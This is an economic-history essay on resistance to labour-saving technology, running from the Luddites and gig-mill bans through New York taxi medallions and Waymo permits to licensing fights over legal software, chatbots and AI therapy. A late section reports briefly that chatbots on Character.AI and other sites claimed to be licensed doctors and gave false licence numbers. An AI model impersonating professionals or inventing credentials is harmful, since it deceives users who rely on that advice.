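Two machines threatened the finishing workers. The gig mill raised the cloth's nap with teasels on a turning cylinder, and the shearing frame cut it. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, traces the gig mill to the first half of the sixteenth century, when finishing workers fiercely resisted it. Parliament banned it in 1551, and the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century.

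When manufacturers began to ignore the 1551 ban on gig mills, the finishers organised, hired lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce it, while weavers tried to revive Tudor rules on apprenticeship and on the number of looms one master could own. Some shearmen in Wiltshire attacked mills in 1802. Parliament responded in 1803 by suspending the wool statutes, and it renewed the suspension year after year. A parliamentary committee heard evidence from both sides in 1806 and recommended repeal. In 1809, after what Mokyr calls "feverish lobbying by both parties", Parliament abolished the ban.

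Two years later, in 1811, the Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire. They took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where croppers smashed shearing frames, and to the cotton districts of Lancashire. The last wave came in 1816.

Frieden and Silve judge that the Luddite protests were usually more about wages and hours than about machinery, and Mokyr agrees that dislike of new machines was only part of the cause. The modern use of the Luddites' name to mean hatred of machines is therefore misleading. The Nottinghamshire men were stocking knitters who worked on frames, as their trade had done for two centuries, and they broke the frames of employers who cut pay or produced shoddy goods. The Yorkshire croppers fit the popular image most closely because they faced replacement by machines. Even there, people proposed milder measures,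 such as what would now be called a robot tax, with sixpence charged on every yard of machine-finished cloth to support displaced men while they looked for work.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. In 1812 Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for Luddite crimes. The finishing machines spread, and the croppers' trade disappeared within a generation.

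Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, distinguishes de jure political power, which formal institutions confer, from de facto power, which comes from resources, organisation or the threat of violence. The Junkers, who owned the German grain estates, had both. The British textile finishers had only de facto power, and the state's soldiers outnumbered them when they used it.

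### Why opponents turn to politics

A wool finisher could respond to the gig mill in the market only by accepting lower pay, because buyers would choose machine-finished cloth if it was cheaper. Mokyr argues that this is why resistance to technology almost always takes place outside the market. People who stand to lose turn to licensing, safety rules or tariffs, and when those fail, they may resort to strikes or arson.

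Politics suits groups threatened by new technology partly because their losses tend to be concentrated while the gains are spread thinly. Suppose that a machine costs each of 1,000 workers £30 a year and saves each of 2 million customers sixpence. Customers gain £50,000 in total and workers lose £30,000, so the country is better off. But every worker has a reason to travel to London to lobby Parliament, and no customer will make the trip over sixpence.

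Mokyr expects resistance to be fiercest where a skill or piece of equipment is valuable and specific to its use. Whether resistance succeeds depends more on how well the losers can organise, which is easier if they live close together, know one another and have campaigned before. Britain's handloom weavers faced about as serious a threat as any group ever has, and they rioted in the 1820s, but they didn't slow the spread of the power loom. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the "Captain Swing" riots did slow the spread of those machines.

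Whether workers can stop a new machine also depends on the government. In Mokyr's view, Britain led the Industrial Revolution partly because its government consistently sided with innovators, and not because British workers resisted less. French workers seem to have had more success. For much of the eighteenth century, associations of papermakers used sabotage and arson to hold back a machine that beat rags into pulp.

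The gig mill shows how much a change in government attitude can matter. Finishing workers were not rich or powerful in 1551 or in 1809, yet a 1551 law against the machine protected them for more than two centuries. They lost that protection in 1809, although they were better organised by then than their ancestors had been. Even successful local resistance could harm workers. In the west of England, where they resisted most effectively, the wool industry declined.

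Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that people who oppose a technology are usually acting rationally in their own interest. The new jobs that machines created were never the same as the old ones, and they often came with factory discipline and lower status. Mokyr adds that some resistance is useful, because most new ideas are bad. After the First World War, for example, American aircraft makers changed their designs so often that they probably delayed the arrival of a cheap, standard plane.

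### Losing income and losing power

The economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull turned the idea of vested interests into a formal model in 1996. In it, people spend time learning to use a particular technology, and their skills lose value when a better one arrives. They also vote on whether to allow the better one. People who have already learned the old technology tend to vote against the new one, while those who have yet to learn any have less to lose. The economy can stagnate for a long time as a result, even when everyone votes in their own interest.

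The model also implies that people who gain from one new technology may oppose the next. Mokyr gives the example of printing. Guilds of scribes fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers then formed their own guilds, which were much better at stopping change. In 1772 the master printers of Basel went to court to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a stronger press with metal parts.

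In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) object to theories of this kind. They argue that a group powerful enough to ban a technology should also be powerful enough to allow it and tax the people who profit from it. Because the new technology creates more wealth, this could leave the group richer than a ban would. They also note that economic losers have seldom stopped a major change, and give the Luddites as an example.

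They argue that new technology can shift political power, and that a group that loses power can't make the winners keep paying it. In their model, the ruler is also a monopolist who uses an old technology, and a rival has a better one. The ruler stays in power with probability q after blocking the rival and with probability s after allowing it, where s is no higher than q. Blocking costs C, and the old technology earns a profit of Π. A ruler can collect at most T in tax from citizens and at most R from the rival.

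A ruler who blocks expects q × T + Π − C, since the old business survives even if the ruler is overthrown. One who allows the rival expects s × (T + R), because the old business is gone and only someone in power can collect taxes. Blocking therefore pays when

(q − s) × T + Π − s × R > C

Suppose that T is 100, Π is 20, R is 30 and C is 5.

| Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler allows the rival | Left side of the formula | Decision |
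|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −10 | Allow |
| 100% | 90% | 3 | Allow |
| 90% | 60% | 32 | Block |
| 40% | 40% | 8 | Block |

A secure ruler lets the technology in, even though it destroys a business worth 20, because taxing the rival brings in 30. Only a large political risk changes that. In the last row, the technology has no effect on the ruler's chance of survival, but the ruler still does better by blocking it, because a ruler who will probably lose power can't count on collecting the tax. So an insecure hold on power can be enough reason to block a technology, whatever causes the insecurity.

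Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European landowners accepted industry and others fought it. Landowners everywhere had reason to worry, because factories drew labourers to the towns, which pushed wages up and rents down. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km and Russia 501 km. In the two eastern empires, rulers and landed elites thought industry would bring political upheaval. Gerschenkron wrote that the Habsburg state came to regard railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia changed course only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how dangerous it was to be backward.

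On this account, the Junkers are an example of an elite that did not block industry, because they were confident of keeping their power. They used their influence to make up for their losses through the tariff. They had wanted the state to protect their incomes, and once it did, they could tolerate factories and railways.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of these differences speculative, and it rests on a handful of countries that differed in many other ways. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) presents a later version of their theory, in which elites are unlikely to block development when they are deeply entrenched or when political competition is strong. They are more likely to block it when they face little competition but still fear losing their place.

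Britain's landowners only partly fit the theory. They dominated Parliament and did not fight industry, as it predicts. But it also predicts that a group with secure power can claim a share of the gains, and they failed to do so. They lost the Corn Laws in 1846 and got no new tariff when grain prices collapsed in the 1870s. Gourevitch finds that British farming interests did not demand protection very strongly. One possible reason is that many great landowners also had income from mines, city property and shares, so cheap grain threatened less of their wealth.

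The Captain Swing rioters had no vote, but they still slowed the adoption of the threshing machine. Their threats to burn barns and break machines made buying one riskier for farmers, whatever Parliament decided. Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that people without political power cannot impede technology is therefore not quite true.

### A test across 23 countries

Historical cases can mislead because writers tend to remember the dramatic ones. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for a general pattern in the spread of 20 technologies across 23 industrial economies between 1788 and 2001. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for the effects it should have.

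According to one theory, lobbying against a new technology is worthwhile only if the technology is not overwhelmingly better than the old one. Before the Bessemer process, steelmakers needed about two weeks to make 50 pounds of steel. A Bessemer converter made five tons in half an hour, and no plausible regulation could have saved the old method. The telephone, by contrast, was at first only about three times as fast as the telegraph, so telegraph companies could gain from obstructing it. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make lawmakers easy to influence should slow down technologies like the telephone more than those like Bessemer steel.

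In China, boat owners and the officials who profited from shipping grain by canal had an interest in stopping railways. The authorities refused permits, and opponents blew up bridges. At the end of the nineteenth century, China had 829 km of track. Spain, whose government had been nearly as autocratic for part of the period, had about 13 times as much in a country one nineteenth the size. Spain had no navigable rivers, so no shipping lobby stood in the way. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

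The full test uses the equation

y = α₀ + α × D + β₁ × X + β₂ × R + β₃ × (I × R) + ε

y measures how widely a country uses a technology in a given five-year period. D accounts for the normal spread of each technology over time, and X covers national income, schooling and electricity production. R stands for four features of a country's institutions. I equals 1 if the new technology has a close competitor and 0 otherwise. The coefficients in β₃ measure how much more the institutions matter when there is an old industry worth defending.

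In the version below, I equals 1 only if the old technology also required large investments, as railways and telegraph networks did. Such industries have few firms, so the firms can lobby together more easily. The estimates come from 2,452 observations.

| Institution | Effect on other technologies | Extra effect when an established industry competes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (per point, scale up to 10) | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
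| Military government | +0.16 | −0.88 | −0.72 |
| Independence of the legislature (per point, 0 to 3) | +0.14 | −0.35 | −0.21 |
| Effectiveness of the courts (per point, 0 to 10) | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.13 |

All four extra effects are statistically significant and go in the direction that Comin and Hobijn predicted. Most of the measures of use are logarithms, so the total of −0.72 means that military government was associated with roughly half as much use of a technology that had a close competitor. A legislature that answers to nobody else is also easier to lobby, and independent legislatures were associated with slower adoption. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the effect of lobbying equals about half of the variation between countries in the spread of technologies with a close competitor.

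Democracies did not adopt technologies with established competitors noticeably faster than other countries with similar incomes and schooling. Democracy's extra effect on these technologies is positive mainly because democracies were slower to adopt the other technologies, which the lobbying theory does not explain.

The finding on legislatures is also more robust than those on democracy and military rule. When Comin and Hobijn compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate for legislatures barely changed, while the other two fell by about half. Their measure of the courts is weak because it dates from the early 1980s and they apply it to two centuries.

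The test is about established producers, such as telegraph companies, defending their markets. It provides little evidence about workers, since industrial robots were the only labour-saving technology in the data. Comin and Hobijn also note that it would miss cases where elites block a technology to keep political power. Still, their reasoning about investment helps explain why the wool finishers were in a weak position. A telegraph company had to spend heavily on wires before it could send messages, so it had few competitors and large profits to spend on influence, whereas a cropper needed only a pair of shears, which thousands of other men also had.

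## Taxi licence owners, ride-hailing and driverless cars

Owners of New York taxi licences had bought their legal protection, unlike the wool finishers, who lost one they had never had to buy. Some owners had paid more than $1 million for a licence, and some had bought theirs from the city itself. When ride-hailing companies such as Uber arrived, the price of a licence collapsed, and the owners sought help from the government that had created their property.

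### How a limit on taxis became property

In the 1930s at least 16,900 taxis competed for passengers on New York's streets, and the city's aldermen blamed the glut for drivers' low earnings. In 1937 they passed the Haas Act, which let existing owners keep their licences, known as medallions, and capped the total at 13,595. Some owners later let theirs lapse. According to the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), the number fell to 11,787 in the 1940s and stayed there until 1996. Medallion owners had a near-monopoly on passengers who hailed a cab in the street, and they could sell their medallions to anyone the city approved.

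Because the limit kept competitors out, each cab earned a rent, and the price of a medallion came to include the rent that buyers expected in later years. Suppose that a medallion brings in $30,000 a year more than the car and the driver's time cost. If buyers want a 5% return and expect the rent to grow by 2% a year, they will pay

yearly rent / (required return − expected growth) = $30,000 / (0.05 − 0.02) = $1 million

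If they start to expect the rent to shrink by 10% a year, the price drops to $30,000 / (0.05 + 0.10), or $200,000, even though the cab still takes in as much money as before.

Actual medallion prices moved about as far. A medallion cost $2,500 just after the Second World War and $100,000 in 1985. At the city's auction in February 2014, medallions for individual owners sold for an average of $863,742, and a month later medallions for companies averaged $1.16 million. By November 2019 the average price was $164,518. Over roughly the same period, daily trips in medallion cabs fell from 485,000 to 296,000, while daily trips with the app companies reached 600,000.

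Ride-hailing may not have been the only cause of the crash. Brian Rosenthal, who investigated the trade for the New York Times, found that a small group of industry leaders had pushed prices up and steered thousands of drivers into reckless loans. The R Street Institute's *NYC's Taxi Medallion Crisis is a Case Study in Government Malfeasance*, written from a market-liberal position, stresses another of his findings, that nearly all the industry veterans he interviewed expected a crash even without Uber. Many of them were lenders with reason to blame Uber, so their view deserves some weight. But a cab's costs don't fall much when it carries fewer passengers, so losing four trips in ten could by itself have eliminated most of the rent.

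### Who lost the money

Many buyers borrowed against the medallion. The Task Force found that a typical loan charged 3% to 4% interest and fell due after three or four years, but its monthly payments were set as if it would be repaid over 25 to 30 years. Owners expected to replace each loan with a new one. On a loan of $650,000 at 3.5%, with payments spread over 30 years, an owner would pay about $2,900 a month and still owe about $611,000 after three years. A lender would readily have renewed that loan in 2014. By January 2018 the average medallion sold for $188,796, less than a third of the remaining debt.

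How much an owner lost depended mainly on when they had bought. A fleet company that bought its medallions in 1985 could still sell them in 2019 for more than it had paid, before adjusting for inflation, and it had collected rent for 34 years. A buyer in 2014 paid a price that already included decades of expected rent. Even if prices had held, that buyer would have earned only a normal return, because the benefit of the 1937 limit had already gone to earlier owners and the city.

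Some lenders also lost heavily. Three credit unions that specialised in medallion loans failed while holding about $1 billion of them. Their failures cost the federal fund that insures credit unions roughly $765 million. Other bankers and brokers had taken their profits before the crash.

Owner-drivers had the fewest other resources. The roughly 450 who answered a city survey had a median debt of $499,000. More than 950 medallion owners filed for bankruptcy, and some borrowers seem to have kept their loans only by putting up their homes as security. One driver, Mohammed Hoque, earned about $30,000 in the year he signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. Medallions like his had just sold for nearly $1 million.

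### Lawsuits, a cap and debt relief

Medallion owners first went to court over green taxis, which Mayor Michael Bloomberg created in the early 2010s to accept street hails outside the busiest parts of Manhattan and the airports. Lawsuits by owners and others delayed the green taxis but did not stop them. In 2015 credit unions that had lent against medallions sued the city over Uber, arguing that tapping an app was a kind of street hail, which only medallion cabs could accept in central Manhattan. A state judge rejected the argument and wrote that owners could not reasonably have expected a medallion to shield them from new technology.

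Owners also wanted the city to limit the number of ride-hailing cars. CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* quotes owner Carolyn Protz, who complained in 2017 of "too many drivers chasing too few passengers" and said the city had "abdicated its responsibility". Mayor Bill de Blasio and the City Council had tried to impose a cap in 2015, when the city had about 60,000 for-hire vehicles, but gave up after Uber campaigned against it. In 2018, when there were about 130,000, the council stopped issuing new licences for a year while officials studied traffic and drivers' pay. The Taxi and Limousine Commission later extended the pause.

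The cap probably passed in 2018 because medallion owners were no longer the only people who stood to gain from it. Drivers already working for the apps also had too many competitors, and congestion affected everyone else. The cap came too late for medallion owners, since it left in place nearly ten times as many for-hire vehicles as there were medallions, and medallion prices did not recover.

Once the rent was gone, an indebted driver stood to gain more from a smaller debt than from a limit on competitors. In July 2019 the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, criticised the mayor's proposals for leaving out debt forgiveness. The Task Force then recommended that public and private investors buy the loans cheaply and reduce them. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020) endorsed a plan under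 which lenders would write down the loans and the city would guarantee the rest.

In 2021 drivers went on hunger strike for this plan, and Zohran Mamdani, then a state legislator, joined them. The city agreed to guarantee the reduced loans. Brooklyn Eagle (2025) reports that monthly payments fell to $1,122, less than half the median in the earlier survey, and that about 3,000 drivers got relief. The city extended the programme in 2022.

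Debt relief was easier to grant than it looks. Investors were already buying medallion loans for far less than face value, so writing them down mostly meant admitting losses lenders had already suffered. A guarantee costs the city money only when a borrower defaults. It also helped that the people asking were drivers facing ruin, not fleet owners, and that some of their colleagues had killed themselves.

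### An old privilege and a fair claim

Medallion owners depended on a legal limit from the start, and they were suing to keep out green taxis before Uber had become a serious competitor. They are therefore a poor example of people who abandon free markets when technology threatens them. But some did change the kind of help they wanted, asking for compensation once limits on competition could no longer save the value of their property.

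People defending a privilege can still have a fair claim, especially if they paid full price for it. In February 2014 the city set a minimum bid of $650,000 for individual medallions and promoted the auction with a chart of rising prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market". Three years earlier, an analyst at the Taxi and Limousine Commission had warned in an internal memo that medallions seemed to be selling for more than they were worth. Between 2002 and 2014 the city made more than $855 million from medallion sales and the tax on transfers. It then licensed tens of thousands of cars to do almost the same work without a medallion.

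In Windels Marx's *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!* (2020), the lawyer Matthew Daus argues that any rescue should start with owner-drivers who bought medallions at the last three auctions. By his figures, the city gained more than $409 million from those sales, and he thinks it should find the money to repay these owner-drivers. The Task Force puts the proceeds at about $359 million.

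One argument against compensation is that a medallion gave its owner special rights over street hails but never an exclusive right to carry people who booked ahead. Since 1987 medallion cabs had not been allowed to take bookings by radio. The 2014 pamphlet also warned that past performance did not guarantee future results. Most owners had bought their medallions from other owners, who kept most of the money. Finally, if the state had to compensate everyone who paid for a privilege, it could hardly afford to end one, however much the privilege cost passengers.

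These objections are strong against paying every owner the peak price, and even stronger against keeping competitors out for good. They are weaker against compensating a driver who bought one medallion from the city in 2014 after reading its advertising. The relief programme was closer to that kind of compensation, since it reduced debts and didn't try to restore the price of a medallion.

### Permits for driverless taxis

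Driverless taxis threaten drivers' work directly, and drivers have been more successful at keeping them out than medallion owners were with Uber. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, but New York is not one of them. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby.

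In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel. Vital City reports that the city's transport department recorded no collisions. But Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and his administration let the permit expire on 31 March. West Side Spirit's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* quotes a city spokesman saying that policy on driverless cars would "center workers and their well-being".

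In January the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed a more limited opening that would have let cities outside New York City opt into driverless pilots and charged each company a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan a month later. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, attributes the withdrawal to an alliance of labour unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group that Uber funds. Two legislators have since introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. In September Waymo helped to launch and fund a campaign group with several former officials on its advisory board. At that point no company had permission to run a driverless service in the state.

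Both sides argue mainly about safety. The Transport Workers Union says Waymo's cars have blocked emergency crews and endangered children getting on and off school buses. Waymo admits that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, Texas. Its supporters point to its crash record, and some disability campaigners back the company because human drivers sometimes refuse blind passengers with guide dogs.

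A research team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner and a prominent sceptic of driverless cars, reported in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the study after Waymo found serious errors. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes with an injury and 87% fewer with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Waymo had only eight test cars in New York, so most of that record must come from different, possibly easier, streets. Even so, the figures make it harder to defend a ban on safety grounds alone.

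In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to include a provision in an economic development bill that would have legalised driverless taxis across the state. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that her office dropped the provision in the spring after meeting labour leaders, including some from a new union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers. In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, where speakers at a committee hearing warned of economic and safety risks, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

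In Minneapolis, where Waymo was already test-driving, some council members wanted a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi. According to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), they were concerned about safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. The council passed the rule, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and in October the council failed to override him. In San Francisco, where Waymo carries paying passengers, a state commission approved the service in 2023 over the objections of city officials, who complained that driverless cars had got in the way of fire engines.

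Timing may partly explain why New York's cap failed in 2015 but its effort to keep Waymo out succeeded. By 2015 Uber had many customers in the city who would have noticed longer waits, whereas Waymo had almost none there in 2026. Waymo's opponents were also well organised, and the company spent only about $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of that year.

Uber has changed its position much more clearly than the medallion owners have. It spent its early years staying ahead of regulators and drivers' unions. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Uber is now asking lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, D.C. to make every robotaxi company offer human drivers as well. In New Jersey, its lobbyists proposed that people drive at least 85% of rides during a three-year pilot.

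Robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, so the company is reacting to losses it expects, much as experienced professionals are with AI. Waymo can take bookings through its own app, which would leave Uber with no commission. But a total ban would hurt Uber too, because although it sold its self-driving unit in 2020, it has since put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in driverless-car companies. A rule that requires human drivers slows Waymo down and keeps Uber's app useful. Manny Pastreich, who leads a New York service workers' union, says pressure from Uber and labour has helped delay driverless cars, but he doesn't expect Uber's support to last.

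## Lawyers, doctors and therapists

A licence to practise law or medicine can't be sold like a taxi medallion, but it too protects its holder's income by keeping competitors out. Licensed professionals often don't need a new law against AI, because American states already forbid unlicensed people to practise law or medicine. Many disputes so far have been about whether those rules cover software, and who decides.

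### How a licence protects a market

To get an occupational licence, people usually have to earn a degree, pass an exam and pay a fee. The law penalises anyone who does the reserved work without a licence. Without that ban, a licence would only be a mark of quality. In most American states, for example, anybody may prepare tax returns for a fee, but only people who have passed the profession's exams may call themselves certified public accountants. A taxpayer can therefore choose a cheaper preparer, but someone who needs a lawsuit drafted must generally hire a lawyer or draft it themselves.

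About a fifth of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. For professionals, the ban on unlicensed practice can raise their incomes above the ordinary return on their training. The ban also protects a professional's whole income, which a capped benefit would not.

Bans on unlicensed practice can apply to software because they define the task, not the tool. Lawmakers wrote them broadly to catch people who did a lawyer's or doctor's work under another name. Nobody can prosecute a program, so the authorities pursue the company that sells it or the professional who relies on it. Members of the profession often hold most of the seats on the board that decides whom to pursue.

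Professionals can defend licensing laws and still oppose other kinds of state intervention. In the late 1940s the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, fought President Truman's plan for national health insurance as "socialized medicine", while supporting state laws that barred unlicensed healers from practising.

### Quicken Family Lawyer

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program containing legal forms, contracts and wills, with instructions for completing them. The body that enforced Texas's ban on unlicensed legal practice took Parsons to court. According to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the Texas Supreme Court appointed the body's six lawyers and three lay members.

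The committee had a good case under existing law. Texas defined legal practice to include any service "requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge", and gave preparing a will as an example. In 1992 a state appeals court had ruled that even a printed manual on wills broke the law, because its author was not a lawyer. On 22 January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, applied the same reasoning to the program, and he later banned its sale in Texas.

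Parsons appealed and also went to the legislature. According to the Texas House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), witnesses from Parsons, another software company and a group called Court Watch testified in committee for a bill to exempt such products. Nobody testified against it, and the State Bar's witness took no side. The committee approved the bill by six votes to none.

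The bill's supporters argued that nobody had documented any consumer complaints about self-help legal materials, while complaints about licensed lawyers were common. They also pointed out that many people with simple problems couldn't afford a lawyer. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", videos in which actors asked the user questions and then gave a legal opinion. They argued that a client could sue an incompetent lawyer or complain to the State Bar, but would have no such remedy against a bad program.

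The new law exempted software that "clearly and conspicuously" stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It took effect at once, and on 29 June the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban on the program, about five months after the lawyers had won it (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*, 1999).

The wider profession hardly fought for the ban, although a commentator in Government Technology saw the case as one of several in which professions answered online competition with old-fashioned regulation. Simple wills and standard contracts bring in a small part of most lawyers' income, so the case is weak evidence of how lawyers would respond to software that threatened their main work. It does show that a profession can control the enforcement of a rule and still lose if legislators rewrite it. In this case, the only organised interest that took part wanted the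 rule rewritten.

### Online legal services

LegalZoom, founded in 2001, went further than Parsons by assembling documents for customers from their answers to questions on its website. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri refused to dismiss a lawsuit by customers who said this was unlicensed practice, reasoning that LegalZoom did more than sell a blank form. The company settled. The North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom to stop in 2008. They settled in 2015, and LegalZoom kept operating there but agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates.

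That settlement came a few months after a 2015 US Supreme Court ruling had made such campaigns riskier. The court ruled that a board controlled by active members of a profession can face competition law like any other business group, unless the state actively supervises it. The case involved North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists. The board had sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop whitening teeth without a dental licence. The court noted that few of the complaints behind this campaign mentioned harm to customers and most were about the low prices non-dentists charged.

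Regulators can also use consumer law, rather than licensing law, to act against a misleading legal product. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission complained that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. In 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, but it could still sell legal help.

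Two states have loosened their rules on legal services. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state suspends certain rules, for legal businesses that had non-lawyer owners or used unlicensed people or software. Arizona's Supreme Court removed its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms from January 2021. Researchers at Stanford Law School who studied both reforms in 2022 found little sign of harm to consumers. They also found that lawyers still did much of the work, so the reforms tested outside ownership more than the replacement of lawyers. In 2025 Arizona licensed the accounting firm KPMG to practise law.

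Most of the profession did not follow. The American Bar Association voted in 2022 to reaffirm its opposition to non-lawyer ownership, and that year California's legislature stopped the state's bar from pursuing a similar sandbox. Judges led the reforms in Utah and Arizona, which probably matters because state supreme courts regulate lawyers and judges don't earn their living from clients' fees.

### Chatbots that give legal advice

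Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of the court documents that people without a lawyer file. Kalish also describes one of the first lawsuits over whether such use makes the AI company an unlicensed lawyer. In it, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it.

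Illinois, where the case is pending, has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The company was on the other side of the dispute, rather than a lawyer losing business or a client who received bad advice. Cheap legal drafting can make an opponent more expensive to fight, even if the drafts are poor.

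New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in April 2025, originally barred companies from letting a chatbot give "substantive" advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) explains that the bill applied to whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot. Injured users could sue, and warning them that the chatbot wasn't human would be no defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. In Texas in 1999, a similar warning had been enough to make the software legal.

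A committee of the New York State Bar Association backed the bill in January 2026, though it did not speak for the whole association. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee argued that unregulated chatbots could mislead and harm the public. But it objected to covering so many professions at once, including land surveying and interior design, and suggested starting where public health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. That order would make sense for a legislator worried about harm, and it would also probably make law one of the first professions covered.

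Critics thought the ban on substantive advice was far too broad. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot with an invented bar number was a real problem, but argued that the bill would leave courts unsure where information ended and legal practice began.

On 26 May 2026 the sponsors narrowed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The amended bill would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The attorney general, instead of injured users, would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators would not be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed their safeguards. The bill would apparently allow a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement if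 it did not pose as a lawyer.

Even this version stalled. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 without a final vote, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers finished passing a different bill that day, on chatbots' conversations with children about mental health. The legislature was willing to restrict chatbots, but it moved faster to protect children than to protect the boundaries of the professions.

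Impersonation is easier to target elsewhere too. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites also produced false medical licence numbers when a journalist prompted them.

### Whom lawyers want as their regulator

Surveys by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and AI tools, reflect lawyers' general distrust of the state. In 2024, 48% of lawyers in UK firms thought the profession should regulate its own use of AI, and 36% thought the government should, the Law Gazette reported. Among in-house lawyers at UK companies, 50% favoured self-regulation and 44% government regulation. In the United States and Canada, only 26% of lawyers favoured government regulation.

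In another Thomson Reuters survey that year, more than two thirds of respondents supported regulation by professional bodies, and 18% wanted a government role as well, according to the Law Gazette (2024). The survey also found that 59% of UK lawyers wanted someone to certify that legal AI tools met professional standards. Lawyers preferred their own institutions in both surveys, but the shares supporting each kind of regulator differed a good deal, so the exact levels probably depend on the wording.

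These surveys covered lawyers' own use of AI, not whether the government should stop a chatbot company from competing with lawyers. A lawyer could consistently oppose state oversight of their own AI use and support a state ban on unlicensed rivals, so the answers can't show how many lawyers favor state intervention against AI competitors.

More recent decisions by the profession follow the same pattern. On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 96-page document covers topics such as checking AI's work, telling clients about it and charging for it. California may put more of this into law. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, describes the state as one of the first to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly.

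### Illinois and AI therapy

Therapists have obtained a much stricter rule than lawyers have. Since August 2025, Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has barred any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need written consent before using it on a recorded session. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent decisions about treatment or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

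Therapists' representatives started the campaign for HB1806. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) calls the bill its own initiative in *HB1806 Passes on the House Floor*. Both chambers passed it unanimously. The branch's legislative director called the result a win for "both public protection and professional integrity" in a release by the state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), which had advised on the law.

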